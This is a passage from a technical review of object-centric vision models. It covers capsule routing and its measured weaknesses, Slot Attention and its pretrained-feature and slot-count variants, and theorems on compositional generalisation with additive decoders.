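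Forbidding deformations, the purest form of the geometric assumption, lowered the average, though results varied widely between runs. Handwritten digits are not rigid, so a decoder that treats them that way will handle some of them poorly.

These experiments show that the network needs its sparsity losses and its encoders. They do not measure how much the geometry contributes to recognising digits because, unlike the experiment with dots, none of them replaces the geometric decoder with a free one.

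### Strokes that change places

To examine the parts directly, Nazabal and colleagues trained the image version on handwritten 4s rotated to every possible angle, then checked which templates the network used for each stroke. With this training set, a lack of rotated examples could not explain a failure.

The network reconstructed the 4s, but its templates didn't always cover the same parts of the digit. In one run, a template covered one piece of the 4 at angles from 45 to 180 degrees and a different piece at the other angles. The upper decoder is designed for parts that keep the same pose relative to the object. If a part switches from one stroke to another as the digit turns, the same object-part matrix can't be correct for both strokes.

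Nazabal and colleagues suggest two reasons why the parts are unstable. First, a straight stroke looks the same after a half turn, so two different poses give the same picture. Second, if one template is a rotated copy of another, the network can use either for the same stroke. In both cases the decoder can draw the image equally well in several ways, and the training objective does not favour the one in which parts keep their identity. They note that Smith and colleagues also found unstable parts in their capsule autoencoder.

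Grouping works much better when the parts are reliable. Nazabal and colleagues built scenes of two to five faces from ready-made eyes, noses, mouths, jaws and hair, and gave their procedure the correct parts. The procedure assigned all the parts correctly in every scene with two or three faces, and in 93.7% of scenes with five.

### How capsules choose their parents in the 2017 network

Most capsule research builds on CapsNet, an earlier network that learned from labelled images (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017, *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*). Each capsule in CapsNet outputs a vector whose length, always below 1, is the probability that its object or part is present, so the network has no separate number for presence. The vector's direction describes the properties of the object or part, including its pose.

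CapsNet's routing procedure, called routing by agreement, decides how strongly each part in one layer contributes to each whole in the next. For part i with output uᵢ and whole j, it works as follows:

1. Part i predicts the vector of whole j by multiplying its own output by a learned matrix: ûⱼᵢ = Wᵢⱼ uᵢ.
2. A score bᵢⱼ, initially zero, measures the connection between them. The part divides its output among the wholes in shares cᵢⱼ = exp(bᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(bᵢₖ), which add up to 1.
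3. Each whole adds up the predictions it receives, weighted by these shares: sⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ ûⱼᵢ.
4. A squashing function shortens the sum to a length below 1 without changing its direction: vⱼ = (|sⱼ|² / (1 + |sⱼ|²)) · (sⱼ / |sⱼ|).
5. The score bᵢⱼ increases by the scalar product of ûⱼᵢ and vⱼ, which is large when the part's prediction points the same way as the whole's output. The procedure then returns to step 2.

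Suppose two strokes could belong to a 4 or a 7. Both strokes predict the vector (1, 0) for the 4, but for the 7 one predicts (1, 0) and the other (−1, 0). At first each stroke sends half its output to each digit. The predictions for the 7 cancel out, while those for the 4 add up to (1, 0), which the squashing function shortens to (0.5, 0). The scores for the 4 therefore rise by 0.5, and its share of each stroke's output goes from 50% to 62%. After another round that share is 75%, and the 4's vector has grown in length from 0.5 to 0.69.

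With three rounds of routing, Sabour and colleagues' network misclassified 0.25% of MNIST digits, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with about four times as many weights. With one round, all the shares stay equal and the network does no real routing, but the error rose only to 0.29%. Routing helped more when two digits overlapped, where the error fell from 7.5% with one round to 5.2% with three.

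CapsNet also did better than the convolutional network on affNIST. After both were trained on shifted digits until they reached about 99.2% on them, CapsNet recognised 79% of the transformed digits and the convolutional network 66%. This advantage is difficult to attribute to routing, however. *An Efficient Agreement Mechanism in CapsNets By Pairwise Product* (2020) reports that the same routing procedure reached 92.1% on affNIST in a different architecture, where a replacement for routing reached 93.9%.

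### Routes that hardly change

If routing works as intended, the shares form a different tree for each image, connecting every active part to the whole it belongs to. Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023), in *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, looked for such trees in 121 versions of CapsNet.

They measured how much each capsule's routes varied between images. For every possible target, they recorded the share that the capsule sent to it in each image and calculated the standard deviation. A route that never changes has a standard deviation of zero. They divided the result by the standard deviation for an ideal capsule, which sends everything to one of n targets in each image and chooses each target equally often:

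√((1/n)(1 − 1/n))

The routing rate is the average of this ratio over all targets, and multiplying it by the number of targets gives the effective number of targets. The table shows the results for a network with five layers of capsules, sixteen in each of the first four and ten in the last. Mitterreiter and colleagues trained it ten times on shifted digits and then tested it on affNIST.

| Layer | Live capsules | Routing rate | Effective number of targets |
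|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0.30 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 14.9 | 0.25 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 7.0 | 0.30 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 5.9 | 0.38 | 3.8 |

Capsules in the second and third layers had fewer than two effective targets, so their output usually went to the same place whatever the image showed. Mitterreiter and colleagues conclude that the network does not form a tree for each image. Routes into the last layer, where labels specify which capsule should be active, were more varied.

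A low rate is not proof on its own, because an elephant's trunk belongs to an elephant in every picture, so a capsule for trunks should always have the same route. Much of the fall from 4.5 targets to 1.8 also comes from having fewer live capsules to connect to. Layers 1 and 3 have the same rate of 0.30, but a capsule in layer 1 has about fifteen live targets available, while one in layer 3 has about six.

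That shortage is a serious problem in itself. Mitterreiter and colleagues call a capsule dead if its output stays close to zero for all images. In the fourth layer of this network, 63% of the capsules were dead, which left fewer than six live ones to distinguish ten digits. In some other versions, up to 84% were dead.

Dead capsules stay dead because training corrects a capsule's outgoing weights in proportion to the capsule's output, and the correction that reaches the capsule is proportional to those weights. Once the output and the weights are both close to zero, neither can grow again. This doesn't happen in the last layer, because its corrections come directly from the labels.

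Two further results support their conclusion. The length of a capsule's vector should stay the same when a digit moves or turns, since the digit is still present, but in the intermediate layers the length changed more the further the digit was moved or turned. In the first layer, all capsules were active for every image, although no digit contains every kind of stroke.

### Permitting a structure and forcing it

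Mitterreiter and colleagues also trained networks in which every part always sent equal shares to all wholes. These networks have no trees, because their shares are the same for every image, yet they classified images more accurately than the networks with routing. Classification therefore doesn't need the trees, and training a network to classify images does little to encourage them.

CapsNet can represent a tree of parts and wholes with some settings of its weights, but not with all of them, and its training objective does little to favour such a tree. A convolutional layer, by contrast, gives the same response to a digit at every position, apart from effects at the edges, whatever its weights are. A layer that connects every pixel to every output can also do this, but only with certain weights.

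The Stacked Capsule Autoencoder enforces more through its architecture. If the object-part matrices stay fixed, changing an object's pose must move all its parts together, whatever the network has learned. The architecture allows a template to cover the same stroke at every angle and the encoder to find the correct pose, but it does not require either. It also allows one object capsule to handle several kinds of digit. The sparsity losses discourage this during training but do not rule it out.

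A structure that the architecture forces also holds for inputs unlike the training images, so a designer can rely on it without testing every case. If the architecture only permits the structure, researchers have to test whether the network has learned it, and good performance on another task is not enough to show this. Forcing a structure is a disadvantage when the structure is wrong, as the rigid digits and the fixed templates for photographs suggest.

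Mitterreiter and colleagues cite other evidence that capsules need more than an architecture that allows them to learn parts and wholes. According to their review, Gu and Tresp found in 2020 that removing routing made capsule networks more robust to affine transformations, and Rawlinson, Ahmed and Kowadlo showed in 2018 that capsules do not specialise without supervision. The latter three researchers' network that reached 90.1% on affNIST without labels included a sparsity constraint, as does the Stacked Capsule Autoencoder.

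Mitterreiter and colleagues based their criticism of routing on the 2017 design. They expect similar problems in networks that calculate their shares in the same way, but they did not test every variant. The Stacked Capsule Autoencoder has no rounds of routing, so their results do not apply directly to it. Its weaknesses are mainly in finding the parts.

### Capsules in 2025 and 2026

Levi and van der Wilk (2025) write in *SynDaCaTE* that researchers have largely forgotten capsules in favour of convolutional and attention-based networks. Work on separating objects without labels has mostly moved to slots, which have no built-in geometry of parts. Levi and van der Wilk also say they know of no evidence that capsule networks learn parts and wholes efficiently, and they designed a set of artificial images to test whether they do.

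One study used images in which lines form characters and characters form words, so the correct parts are always known. CapsNet and a convolutional network first learned to name the object in an image from between 100 and 60,000 examples. CapsNet was much less accurate when there were few examples. Both networks then received information about the parts from a separate network trained to find lines. With this information, both learned from far fewer examples and performed about equally well.

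CapsNet's main difficulty was therefore finding the parts in the image. Even with the parts available, it combined them into wholes no better than an ordinary convolutional network, although its designers built it for this task. The test used the 2017 network and simple drawings, so it doesn't rule out better capsule designs.

Levi and van der Wilk then gave several networks the exact parts of up to three characters, in random order, and tested how well they could infer the characters. A Set Transformer with at least two layers and no built-in object-part matrices had less than a tenth of the error of any alternative. This fits the ablation in which the Stacked Capsule Autoencoder failed without its Set Transformer. But the Set Transformer cannot explain the original advantage on dots, because Kosiorek and colleagues used one with both decoders.

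In 2021, Hinton proposed GLOM, a design meant to address the problems of routing. It gives every location in an image a vector for each level of the part-whole hierarchy, rather than reserving a capsule for each kind of object. A location on the tip of a nose might have one vector for the nostril, one for the nose and one for the face. All locations on the same nose should have matching nose vectors, and all locations on the same face should have matching face vectors. These groups of matching vectors represent the parts and wholes, so the network does not need routing. It can also use the same weights at every location.

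GLOM was a proposal without a working system, and Modi and Rawat (2026), in *Modern GLOM*, still describe an implementation as elusive. They list several attempts since 2021. One study found islands of agreement in a network that other researchers had trained only to recognise actions in video. Modi and Rawat's own earlier system used a large vision network as its teacher. They had assumed that the inner layers of such a network already represent parts and wholes, but they now say this was wrong. When they tried to get several levels from the system at once, its vectors became too similar to distinguish the levels.

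Modi and Rawat's new proposal stores the relation between a part and its whole in the angle between two vectors. Both vectors may turn as long as that angle stays the same, much as a mug and its handle turn together. The images don't determine which angle the network should choose, which they list as an open problem. They claim that a second version of their system can represent several levels of parts and wholes and mark out objects in an image, but they leave the measurements to a later paper.

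Other papers continue to develop the older designs. *Hierarchical Object-Centric Learning with Capsule Networks* (2024) still cites CapsNet's results on transformed digits and new viewpoints as advantages. *PR-CapsNet* (2025) applies routing to graphs (networks of linked items) rather than images. *FastCaps* (2025) removes unneeded weights and simplifies routing so that capsule networks run faster on specialised chips. It names medical and driving applications.

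## How slots compete to explain an image

Like capsules, slot-based networks describe each object separately, but they don't use templates or object-part matrices. They start with a few interchangeable vectors, called slots, and divide the image among them using a procedure similar to clustering. *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) introduced the version that most later work builds on.

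### Dividing the patches

A convolutional network first turns the image into dense features, a grid with one vector for each small patch. Each vector also encodes its patch's position. Slot Attention then turns these N vectors, x₁ to x_N, into K slots, s₁ to s_K.

Each slot starts as a random draw from a normal distribution. The network learns the mean and spread of this distribution, which are the same for all slots. The randomness is necessary because all slots follow the same update rules, so two slots with identical starting values would receive identical updates and remain identical.

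The network then scores how well each patch i matches each slot j:

Mᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ) · q(sⱼ) / √D

Here k and q are learned linear maps that produce vectors of length D, and the dot is their scalar product. The scores determine how the slots share each patch:

aᵢⱼ = exp(Mᵢⱼ) / Σₗ exp(Mᵢₗ)

The sum runs over all the slots, so the shares of any one patch add up to 1 and the slots compete for them. If a patch has scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three slots, their shares are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the second slot's score rises to 2, the shares become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. The first slot loses almost a third of its share although its own score has not changed.

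Most attention mechanisms normalise over the patches instead of over the slots, so each slot's weights don't depend on the other slots. When Locatello and colleagues tried this, performance fell significantly. All slots share the same k and q, so any slot can describe any object, whereas each whole in CapsNet's routing has its own learned matrices.

Each slot next takes a weighted average of the patches:

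uⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼ v(xᵢ), where wᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / Σₙ aₙⱼ

The map v is a third learned linear map, and n runs over the patches. Because of the division, a slot for a cup receives an update of about the same size as a slot for a large table. A slot that matches nothing also receives a full-sized update, which is a drawback. For example, a slot with a share of 0.09 in every patch gets exactly the same weights as one with 0.67 in every patch.

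This causes trouble in video, as Tran, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Dual-State Slot Attention*. When an object disappears behind another, its slot fills with information from patches that belong to other things. To counter this, Tran and colleagues multiply each weight by the square root of the share, which shrinks the weak slot's update to 0.3 of its size and the strong slot's only to 0.82.

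Finally, a gated recurrent unit, a small network that computes how much of each old value to keep, combines the slot with its update:

sⱼ ← GRU(sⱼ, uⱼ)

Another small network can then add a correction. The procedure repeats from the scoring step, for a total of three rounds during training. After the first round, a slot often covers parts of several objects, but by the end of the second, most slots cover only one.

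Without the learned maps and the learned update, this is a form of soft k-means, a standard clustering method that alternately assigns points to centres and moves each centre to the average of its points. Locatello and colleagues tested that version on CLEVR6, a set of computer-generated scenes with up to six simple shapes. They used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), excluding the background, to measure how well the grouping of pixels matched the true objects. A random grouping scores 0 and a perfect one 100%. The clustering version scored 75.5%, the full version 98.8%, and an ordinary network that produced the slots in a fixed order, without competition, 60.4%.

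### Drawing each slot separately

The decoder copies a slot to every position of a grid, adds information about the positions, and passes the grid through a convolutional network. For every pixel p, this gives a colour cⱼ(p) and a mask score αⱼ(p). The decoder does this for each slot separately, with the same weights, and then combines the results:

x̂(p) = Σⱼ mⱼ(p) cⱼ(p), where mⱼ(p) = exp(αⱼ(p)) / Σₗ exp(αₗ(p))

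Training minimises the squared difference between x̂ and the real image. The masks mⱼ show which pixels each slot accounts for, and researchers compare them with the true outlines of the objects.

A slot decoder can draw any shape it has learned, whereas a capsule autoencoder uses fixed templates. The slot decoder's main constraint is that it decodes each slot separately. When it draws a cube from one slot, it cannot use the others, so that slot must contain everything needed to draw the cube. Proofs about what slot decoders learn also rely on this separation.

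### What slots assume and what they leave out

Slot Attention is built on the assumptions that an image consists of a limited number of things, that the same kind of vector can describe any of them, and that a short description is enough for each. Because slots are interchangeable, two identical red balls can each have their own slot, whereas a capsule can describe only one instance of its object. The number of slots can also change after training. Locatello and colleagues trained a network with seven slots on scenes of up to six objects, and with eleven slots it still segmented scenes of up to ten objects well.

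Slots have no built-in geometry. One vector mixes an object's position, size and colour, and no matrix multiplication ensures that the object's parts move together. The position information added to the patches is absolute, so Slot Attention lacks even the shift equivariance of a convolutional layer.

Slots also have no hierarchy. The shares of a patch add up to 1, so a patch on the tip of a nose cannot belong fully to both a slot for the nose and a slot for the face. Unlike a capsule autoencoder, a slot-based network has only one level, so something has to determine whether its slots represent parts, such as wheels, or whole objects, such as cars.

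Locatello and colleagues state that Slot Attention does not distinguish between clustering objects, colours or regions, so the training task has to lead it to objects. In one of five runs on images of simple block shapes, it divided the image into stripes. They left that run out of the average score of 99.5% because its high reconstruction error made it easy to identify. Colour helps a great deal in some scenes. The score was 69.4% on white shapes against a black background, compared with 91.3% on a coloured version of the same kind of image, but removing the colour from CLEVR6 hardly changed the score.

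### Why accurate reconstruction need not separate objects

Suppose a simple shape takes five numbers to describe: two for position and one each for size, colour and type. A scene contains a cube and a ball. If each slot can hold five numbers, a network with two slots can reproduce the scene exactly only by giving each shape its own slot. If each slot can hold ten and the decoder is flexible enough, one slot can describe both shapes while the other stays empty. With four slots, each can describe half a shape. All these solutions have zero reconstruction error, so the training objective does not distinguish between them.

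Engelcke, Parker Jones and Posner (2020) tested the effect of capacity in *Reconstruction Bottlenecks in Object-Centric Generative Models*. They used GENESIS, an older network that divides an image into components, each with its own mask and appearance code. They varied the length of the appearance code and compared a weaker decoder, the grid-copying one that Slot Attention also uses, with a stronger, more flexible convolutional network. They did 90 training runs on three sets of simple artificial scenes.

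GENESIS separated the scenes into objects at every code length from 1 to 256 when it used the weaker decoder, although performance fell slightly at the shortest. With the stronger decoder, it did so only in a narrow range of short codes. With longer codes, it consistently put the whole image into one component, though its reconstructions could still be good.

To find out why, Engelcke and colleagues trained the appearance autoencoders alone, without any division into components. The table shows results for one set of scenes. The target error was 0.5655, and training stopped after 500,000 steps if the network had not reached it.

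| Code length | Weaker decoder | Stronger decoder |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Final error 0.5730 | Final error 0.5697 |
| 16 | Final error 0.5697 | Final error 0.5660 |
| 32 | Final error 0.5676 | Target reached after 79,000 steps |
| 64 | Final error 0.5675 | Target reached after 21,000 steps |
| 256 | Final error 0.5674 | Target reached after 8,000 steps |

The weaker decoder cannot reach the target error on its own, however long the code, so the full network has to divide the image to reduce the error further. The stronger decoder can reach the target without dividing the image. The bias towards objects therefore comes partly from a decoder that is too weak to draw a whole scene, and a stronger decoder can remove it. Engelcke and colleagues expect the same result in other networks with this kind of decoder, but they tested only GENESIS.

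They also point out that this mechanism suits scenes whose components are all about equally complex. In a photograph of a room, a bare wall needs very little capacity and a patterned armchair needs a lot, so no single slot size is right for both.

*Inductive Biases for Object-Centric Representations in the Presence of Complex Textures* (2022) distinguishes two kinds of failure that texture causes. In over-segmentation, several slots split one object, but no slot covers parts of more than one object. In hyper-segmentation, slots collect small clusters of pixels with similar colours, so one slot may contain bits of several objects. In the paper's examples, Slot Attention sometimes over-segments, while MONet, an earlier slot-based network, hyper-segments.

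Slot Attention needs better features to group textured scenes into objects, and a stronger encoder can provide them. But according to *Exploring the Role of the Bottleneck in Slot-Based Models Through Covariance Regularization* (2023), a stronger encoder also loosens the limit on information, which weakens the incentive to keep objects in separate slots.

*Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) found that networks trained with too many slots use the extra ones to split objects into parts. Reducing the number of slots after training does not undo this. Whether the pieces match what people would call parts remained an open question.

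These results are compatible with the flexible slot numbers in the 2020 work, because the damage occurs in training. A network trained with a suitable number of slots still works well when given more later. In *Object-Centric Learning for Real-World Videos by Predicting Temporal Feature Similarities*, Zadaianchuk, Seitzer and Martius (2023) trained their network, VideoSAUR, with seven slots and tested it with one to twelve. Performance fell steadily with fewer than seven slots but stayed fairly good with more.

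### From pixels to pretrained features

By 2022, slot-based networks worked on simple artificial scenes but failed on photographs. In *Bridging the Gap to Real-World Object-Centric Learning*, Seitzer, Horn and colleagues (2022) blamed the training objective. A network can quickly reduce its pixel error by getting the colours roughly right, but this teaches it to separate objects only if each object has its own colour. Making Slot Attention larger was not enough to fix this.

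Their system, DINOSAUR, reconstructs features instead of pixels. The features come from DINO, a network that had already learned from the ImageNet photographs without labels and whose weights stay fixed. If h is the grid of DINO features for an image and y is the decoder's output, training minimises

L = ‖y − h‖²

DINO's features tend to be similar across a single object, even where the pixels differ. For example, a shirt's black and white stripes may have similar features, so one slot can describe the whole shirt using little of its capacity.

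DINOSAUR has two decoders. One decodes each slot separately and combines the results with masks, as before. The other is a Transformer, which predicts the features patch by patch from all the slots and the patches it has already predicted. The Transformer is more powerful, but it doesn't decode the slots separately.

Chatzisavvas, Rigas and colleagues (2026) list scores for these methods in *When Slots Compete*. The measure, mean best overlap (mBO), takes the predicted mask that best fits each true object, divides the area the two share by the total area they cover, and averages the results. PASCAL VOC and COCO are collections of everyday photographs. Many VOC images show one large object, while COCO images often show dozens.

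| What the network reconstructs | VOC, objects | COCO, objects | COCO, classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, each slot separately | 24.6% | 17.2% | 19.2% |
| DINO features, each slot separately | 39.5% | 27.7% | 30.9% |
| DINO features, all slots together | 44.0% | 32.3% | 38.8% |

In the last column, all objects of one class, such as all the people in a photograph, count as a single region. The Transformer decoder gains most by this measure, which suggests that its slots often cover a group of similar objects instead of one.

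The improvement comes with a second source of bias, whatever DINO learned from its training images. Seitzer and colleagues also applied k-means clustering to DINO's features, without slots. On the MOVi scenes, which are computer-generated but contain realistic scanned objects, this worked better than Slot Attention trained on pixels, which did about as well as cutting the image into regular blocks. The pretrained features already contained much of the information about which patches belong together.

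This bias enters mainly through the features the network has to reproduce. An encoder trained from scratch did about as well as the pretrained one when both were trained to reproduce DINO features. Other pretrained networks also worked reasonably well in place of DINO, so the benefit does not depend on one training method.

### Choosing the number of slots

Better features do not determine how many slots an image needs. A fixed number cannot suit both a photograph of one dog and a photograph of a crowded street. *QASA* (Ouyang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows that on COCO, the scores of DINOSAUR and SPOT, a 2024 method that builds on DINOSAUR, vary considerably with the number of slots. AdaSlot, also from 2024, penalised the network for each slot it used, but the reconstruction term favours using more slots, so the two terms conflicted.

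*MetaSlot* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) removes duplicate slots. After running Slot Attention once, it matches each slot to the nearest of 512 learned prototypes. If several slots match the same prototype, it keeps only the first. It then runs Slot Attention again, starting from the prototypes that remain. On COCO, this raised mBO from 27.7% to 29.5% compared with standard Slot Attention. But with a different kind of decoder on textured artificial scenes, the ARI for objects fell from 82.7% to 77.6%.

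The rule may also remove necessary slots. Liu and colleagues show that many prototypes correspond to kinds of object, such as people or umbrellas. If the slots for two people in a photograph both match the prototype for people, the rule keeps only one slot. This brings back a limitation of capsules that interchangeable slots had removed.

QASA scores each slot by how concentrated its attention is. A slot wins a patch if it has the largest share of the attention on that patch, and its quality is the sum of its shares in the patches it wins divided by the sum of all its shares. A slot with a share of 0.8 in ten patches that it wins and 0.1 in twenty that it loses has a quality of 8/(8 + 2) = 0.8. During training, the network selects slots in order of quality, skipping those that mostly repeat what the selected slots already cover, until the selection accounts for 80% of the patches. The decoder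 largely ignores the remaining slots during training, but all slots compete again afterwards.

With up to 33 slots on COCO, this selection raised mBO from 25.5% to 36.7%, which shows how much surplus slots can lower the score. Ouyang and colleagues report an average gain of 8.4 points over AdaSlot and MetaSlot. Part of this gain comes from a stronger decoder, since it was 4.7 points with the simpler decoder that those methods used. The quality score measures how sharply a slot's region stands out, so a slot that covers exactly one sleeve could score as well as one that covers the whole person.

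Chatzisavvas and colleagues merge slots instead of discarding them. For two slots with shares pₙ and qₙ in patch n, they calculate

overlap = Σₙ pₙqₙ / Σₙ (pₙ + qₙ − pₙqₙ)

The network replaces the two slots that overlap most with their weighted average, and repeats this until no overlap exceeds a threshold estimated from the training images. Adding merging to DINOSAUR raised mBO for classes on VOC from 51.2% to 55.3%. Switching off the surplus slots without merging them gave 51.15%, so the gain came from combining their contents rather than from having fewer slots.

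Merging can repair a split in which two slots compete for the same patches, but not one that divides an object cleanly into parts. If two slots each have half of every patch on a dog and nothing elsewhere, the formula gives an overlap of 0.25/0.75, or one third. If one slot has the head and the other has the body, with no shared patches, their overlap is zero and they will never merge.

The table gives mBO for individual objects. Each row compares a method with the system it modifies or competes with, but encoders and settings differ between rows, so scores from different rows can't be used to rank the methods.

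| Method | Comparison | Images | Comparison score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaSlot | Slot Attention | COCO | 27.7% | 29.5% |
| MetaSlot | VideoSAUR | YouTube videos | 30.8% | 33.7% |
| QASA | SPOT | COCO | 35.0% | 36.7% |
| QASA | SPOT | MOVi-C | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| Merging | DINOSAUR | VOC | 44.0% | 47.8% |
| Merging | SPOT | MOVi-C | 47.3% | 49.5% |

Most of the gains are a few points, and even at 36.7% on COCO, the best mask for a typical object fits poorly. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that QASA falls slightly behind on the artificial MOVi-C scenes because the number of objects varies less there, so a well-chosen fixed number of slots is effective.

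Some published gains look much larger because they are measured by ARI. MetaSlot raised the ARI for objects in the YouTube videos from 49.0% to 67.3%, while mBO rose by only 2.9 points. Chatzisavvas and colleagues found that merging doubled the ARI on another set of MOVi scenes, from 32% to 64%, but they left ARI out of their main comparisons because it favours networks that divide a scene too coarsely.

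## When a built-in structure guarantees generalisation to new combinations

Slot Attention's design does not guarantee that it will handle new combinations of objects, even when it gives each object its own slot. *Provable Compositional Generalization for Object-Centric Learning* (Wiedemer, Brady and colleagues, 2023) gives conditions under which an autoencoder trained on some combinations is certain to handle the rest. It extends a theorem about training data that include every combination, from *Provably Learning Object-Centric Representations* (2023).

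### Two shapes at similar heights

Their simplest example is a picture of a triangle and a circle that move only up and down. Suppose the triangle stays in the left half of the picture and the circle in the right half, and their heights, z₁ and z₂, range from 0 to 1. In every training image, the heights differ by at most 0.2. The training images include each shape at every height, but only 36% of the possible pairs of heights. None of them shows the triangle at 0.9 with the circle at 0.1.

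An image is x = f(z₁, …, z_K), where the latent zₖ is a list of numbers that describes object k, and f turns these lists into an image. Wiedemer and colleagues assume that f is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so each image comes from only one set of latents. They also assume that the training images show every state of each object, though not every combination of states.

Slot identifiability means that each learned slot holds all the information about exactly one true object and none about the others. For an encoder E and a decoder D, this requires two things. The autoencoder must reproduce every training image exactly, and its slots ẑ = E(x) must satisfy

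ẑₖ = hₖ(z_π(k)) for every k

where π is some reordering of the objects and each hₖ is a smooth function with a smooth inverse. The first slot could hold 5 − 2z₂, which determines the circle's height and does not depend on the triangle's. It could not hold z₁ + z₂. The network generalises compositionally if the equation also holds for the combinations missing from training.

Images alone cannot determine the latents, so any guarantee requires restricting either the latents or the decoder. Assuming independent latents would not suit this example, because in training the height of one shape nearly determines the height of the other. Wiedemer and colleagues therefore restrict the decoder.

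### One slot per pixel

Their first condition, called compositionality, is that each pixel responds to small changes in at most one slot:

if ∂fₙ/∂zₖ ≠ 0, then ∂fₙ/∂zⱼ = 0 for every other slot j

Here fₙ is the value of pixel n. In the example, moving the triangle changes pixels only in the left half, and moving the circle changes pixels only in the right half. Both f and the learned decoder must meet this condition.

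In addition, f must be irreducible, which means roughly that no object consists of unrelated pieces. An object's latents can change any group of the pixels it affects in some number of independent ways. However those pixels are divided into two groups, the numbers for the two groups must add up to more than the number for all the pixels together. If a slot described two dots that moved up and down independently, each dot's pixels could change in one way and the two dots together in two. Since 1 + 1 is not greater than 2, the pair is reducible, and a network could just as well group one of the dots with part of another object. The triangle meets the condition because its top, its bottom and the whole triangle can each change in one way, and 1 + 1 is greater than 1.

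The first theorem is that an autoencoder slot-identifies the training data if it reconstructs them perfectly, its decoder meets the one-slot-per-pixel condition on the training data, and the training combinations form a convex set. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members, as the diagonal strip of similar heights does.

To see why the theorem holds in the example, suppose the first learned slot depended on both heights. The decoder must use this slot to draw some pixel n, or its information would be lost. By the chain rule,

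∂fₙ/∂z₁ = (∂Dₙ/∂ẑ₁)(∂ẑ₁/∂z₁)

∂fₙ/∂z₂ = (∂Dₙ/∂ẑ₁)(∂ẑ₁/∂z₂)

All the factors on the right are nonzero, so the pixel would change with both the triangle and the circle. No pixel in the true images does this, so at any point the slot can depend on only one height.

Convexity extends this conclusion from single points to the whole training set. For example, two training images might both have the triangle at height 0.5, with the circle at 0.4 in one and 0.6 in the other. Because the training set is convex, it also includes every circle height in between. The triangle's slot does not respond to the circle at any of these heights, so it has the same value in both images. If the training set had a gap between them, the network could use one code for the triangle when the circle was low and another when the circle was high.

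### Adding up one image per slot

The first theorem covers only combinations that occur in training. A decoder could meet its conditions and still leave out the circle whenever the heights differed by much more than 0.2. Wiedemer and colleagues rule this out with an additive decoder, which draws one image from each slot and adds the images together:

D(ẑ) = φ₁(ẑ₁) + … + φ_K(ẑ_K)

Their second theorem applies to an autoencoder that slot-identifies the training data and has an additive decoder. If f also meets the one-slot-per-pixel condition for all combinations, the decoder will draw every combination correctly when it receives the right slots.

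The proof first shows that f itself must be a sum of one image per object. In such a sum, moving the circle changes the picture by the same amount wherever the triangle is. This makes it possible to calculate the unseen picture with the triangle at 0.9 and the circle at 0.1. Start with both shapes at 0.9 and lower the circle in four steps of 0.2. The effect of each step appears in two training images that have the triangle close to the circle:

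f(0.9, 0.1) = f(0.9, 0.9)
 + [f(0.8, 0.7) − f(0.8, 0.9)]
 + [f(0.6, 0.5) − f(0.6, 0.7)]
 + [f(0.4, 0.3) − f(0.4, 0.5)]
 + [f(0.2, 0.1) − f(0.2, 0.3)]

Every image on the right occurs in training. An additive decoder that draws all of them correctly must therefore draw the image on the left correctly too.

Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) developed a similar theory at about the same time in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their example has two balls that are never both high in the training images. They prove that additivity can identify the slots even without the one-slot-per-pixel condition, if the functions φₖ are sufficiently nonlinear. Two objects may affect the same pixel as long as their contributions are summed, like the light of two lamps on a wall. The latents may depend on one another, and the set of training combinations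 can have almost any shape.

Most slot-based networks do not have additive decoders, because the slots share each pixel through their masks and so affect one another's contributions.

### Training the encoder on recombined codes

Even if the decoder can draw every combination, the encoder may give it the wrong slots, as happened with rotated digits in capsule autoencoders. For example, an encoder could output the circle's correct height when this is within 0.2 of the triangle's, and otherwise output the nearest height within that range. It would make no mistakes on the training images. But for a triangle at 0.9 and a circle at 0.1, it would output 0.7 for the circle, and the decoder would draw the circle there.

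Wiedemer and colleagues prevent such errors with a second training objective, the compositional consistency loss:

L_cons = average of ‖E(D(z′)) − z′‖²

To make z′, they encode two training images and take each slot at random from one or the other. The decoder turns z′ into an image, the encoder encodes that image, and the loss measures how far the result is from z′. For example, z′ could combine the triangle's slot from an image with both shapes at height 0.9 and the circle's slot from an image with both at 0.1. If each slot holds its shape's height, z′ is (0.9, 0.1), the faulty encoder returns (0.9, 0.7), and the loss is 0.6² = 0.36. The encoder may return the slots in a different order, so the training procedure matches them to the slots of z′ before computing the loss.

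The third theorem combines the earlier conditions with this loss. The true process f must be compositional and irreducible, and the training combinations must form a convex set that shows every state of each object. The decoder must be additive, and compositional on the codes of the training images. If the reconstruction loss L_rec then satisfies

L_rec + λL_cons = 0 for some λ > 0

the whole autoencoder generalises compositionally. Additivity matters for the encoder as well, because it ensures that the drawings used to train it are correct. The theorem requires both losses to be exactly zero, and it does not guarantee that training will achieve this.

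### What happened in practice

Wiedemer and colleagues tested the theory on images of two coloured shapes, each a triangle or a square, against a black background. The shapes varied in position, size and colour. In the 100,000 training images, the two shapes always had similar properties, except for a horizontal offset that separated them. The test images showed dissimilar pairs.

The researchers trained an autoencoder with an additive decoder for 100 epochs on reconstruction alone, then for another 200 with the consistency loss added. To test the decoder separately, they matched each image of a new combination with two familiar images, each containing one of its shapes in the same state. They then combined the slots from the familiar images and passed them to the decoder. It drew the new combinations well even before the consistency loss was added, but the encoder needed that loss to recover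 them. The decoder also moved towards making each pixel depend on one slot, although the training didn't explicitly require this.

They then modified Slot Attention one step at a time. The additive version replaced the shared masks with a separate mask for each slot. The scores below are for new combinations. The first column shows how well the true properties of each shape can be predicted from its slot, where 1 is perfect. On familiar combinations, all versions scored 0.99 on both measures.

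| Version of Slot Attention | Slots | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Additive decoder | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Additive decoder, consistency loss, fixed starting slots | 0.94 | 0.92 |

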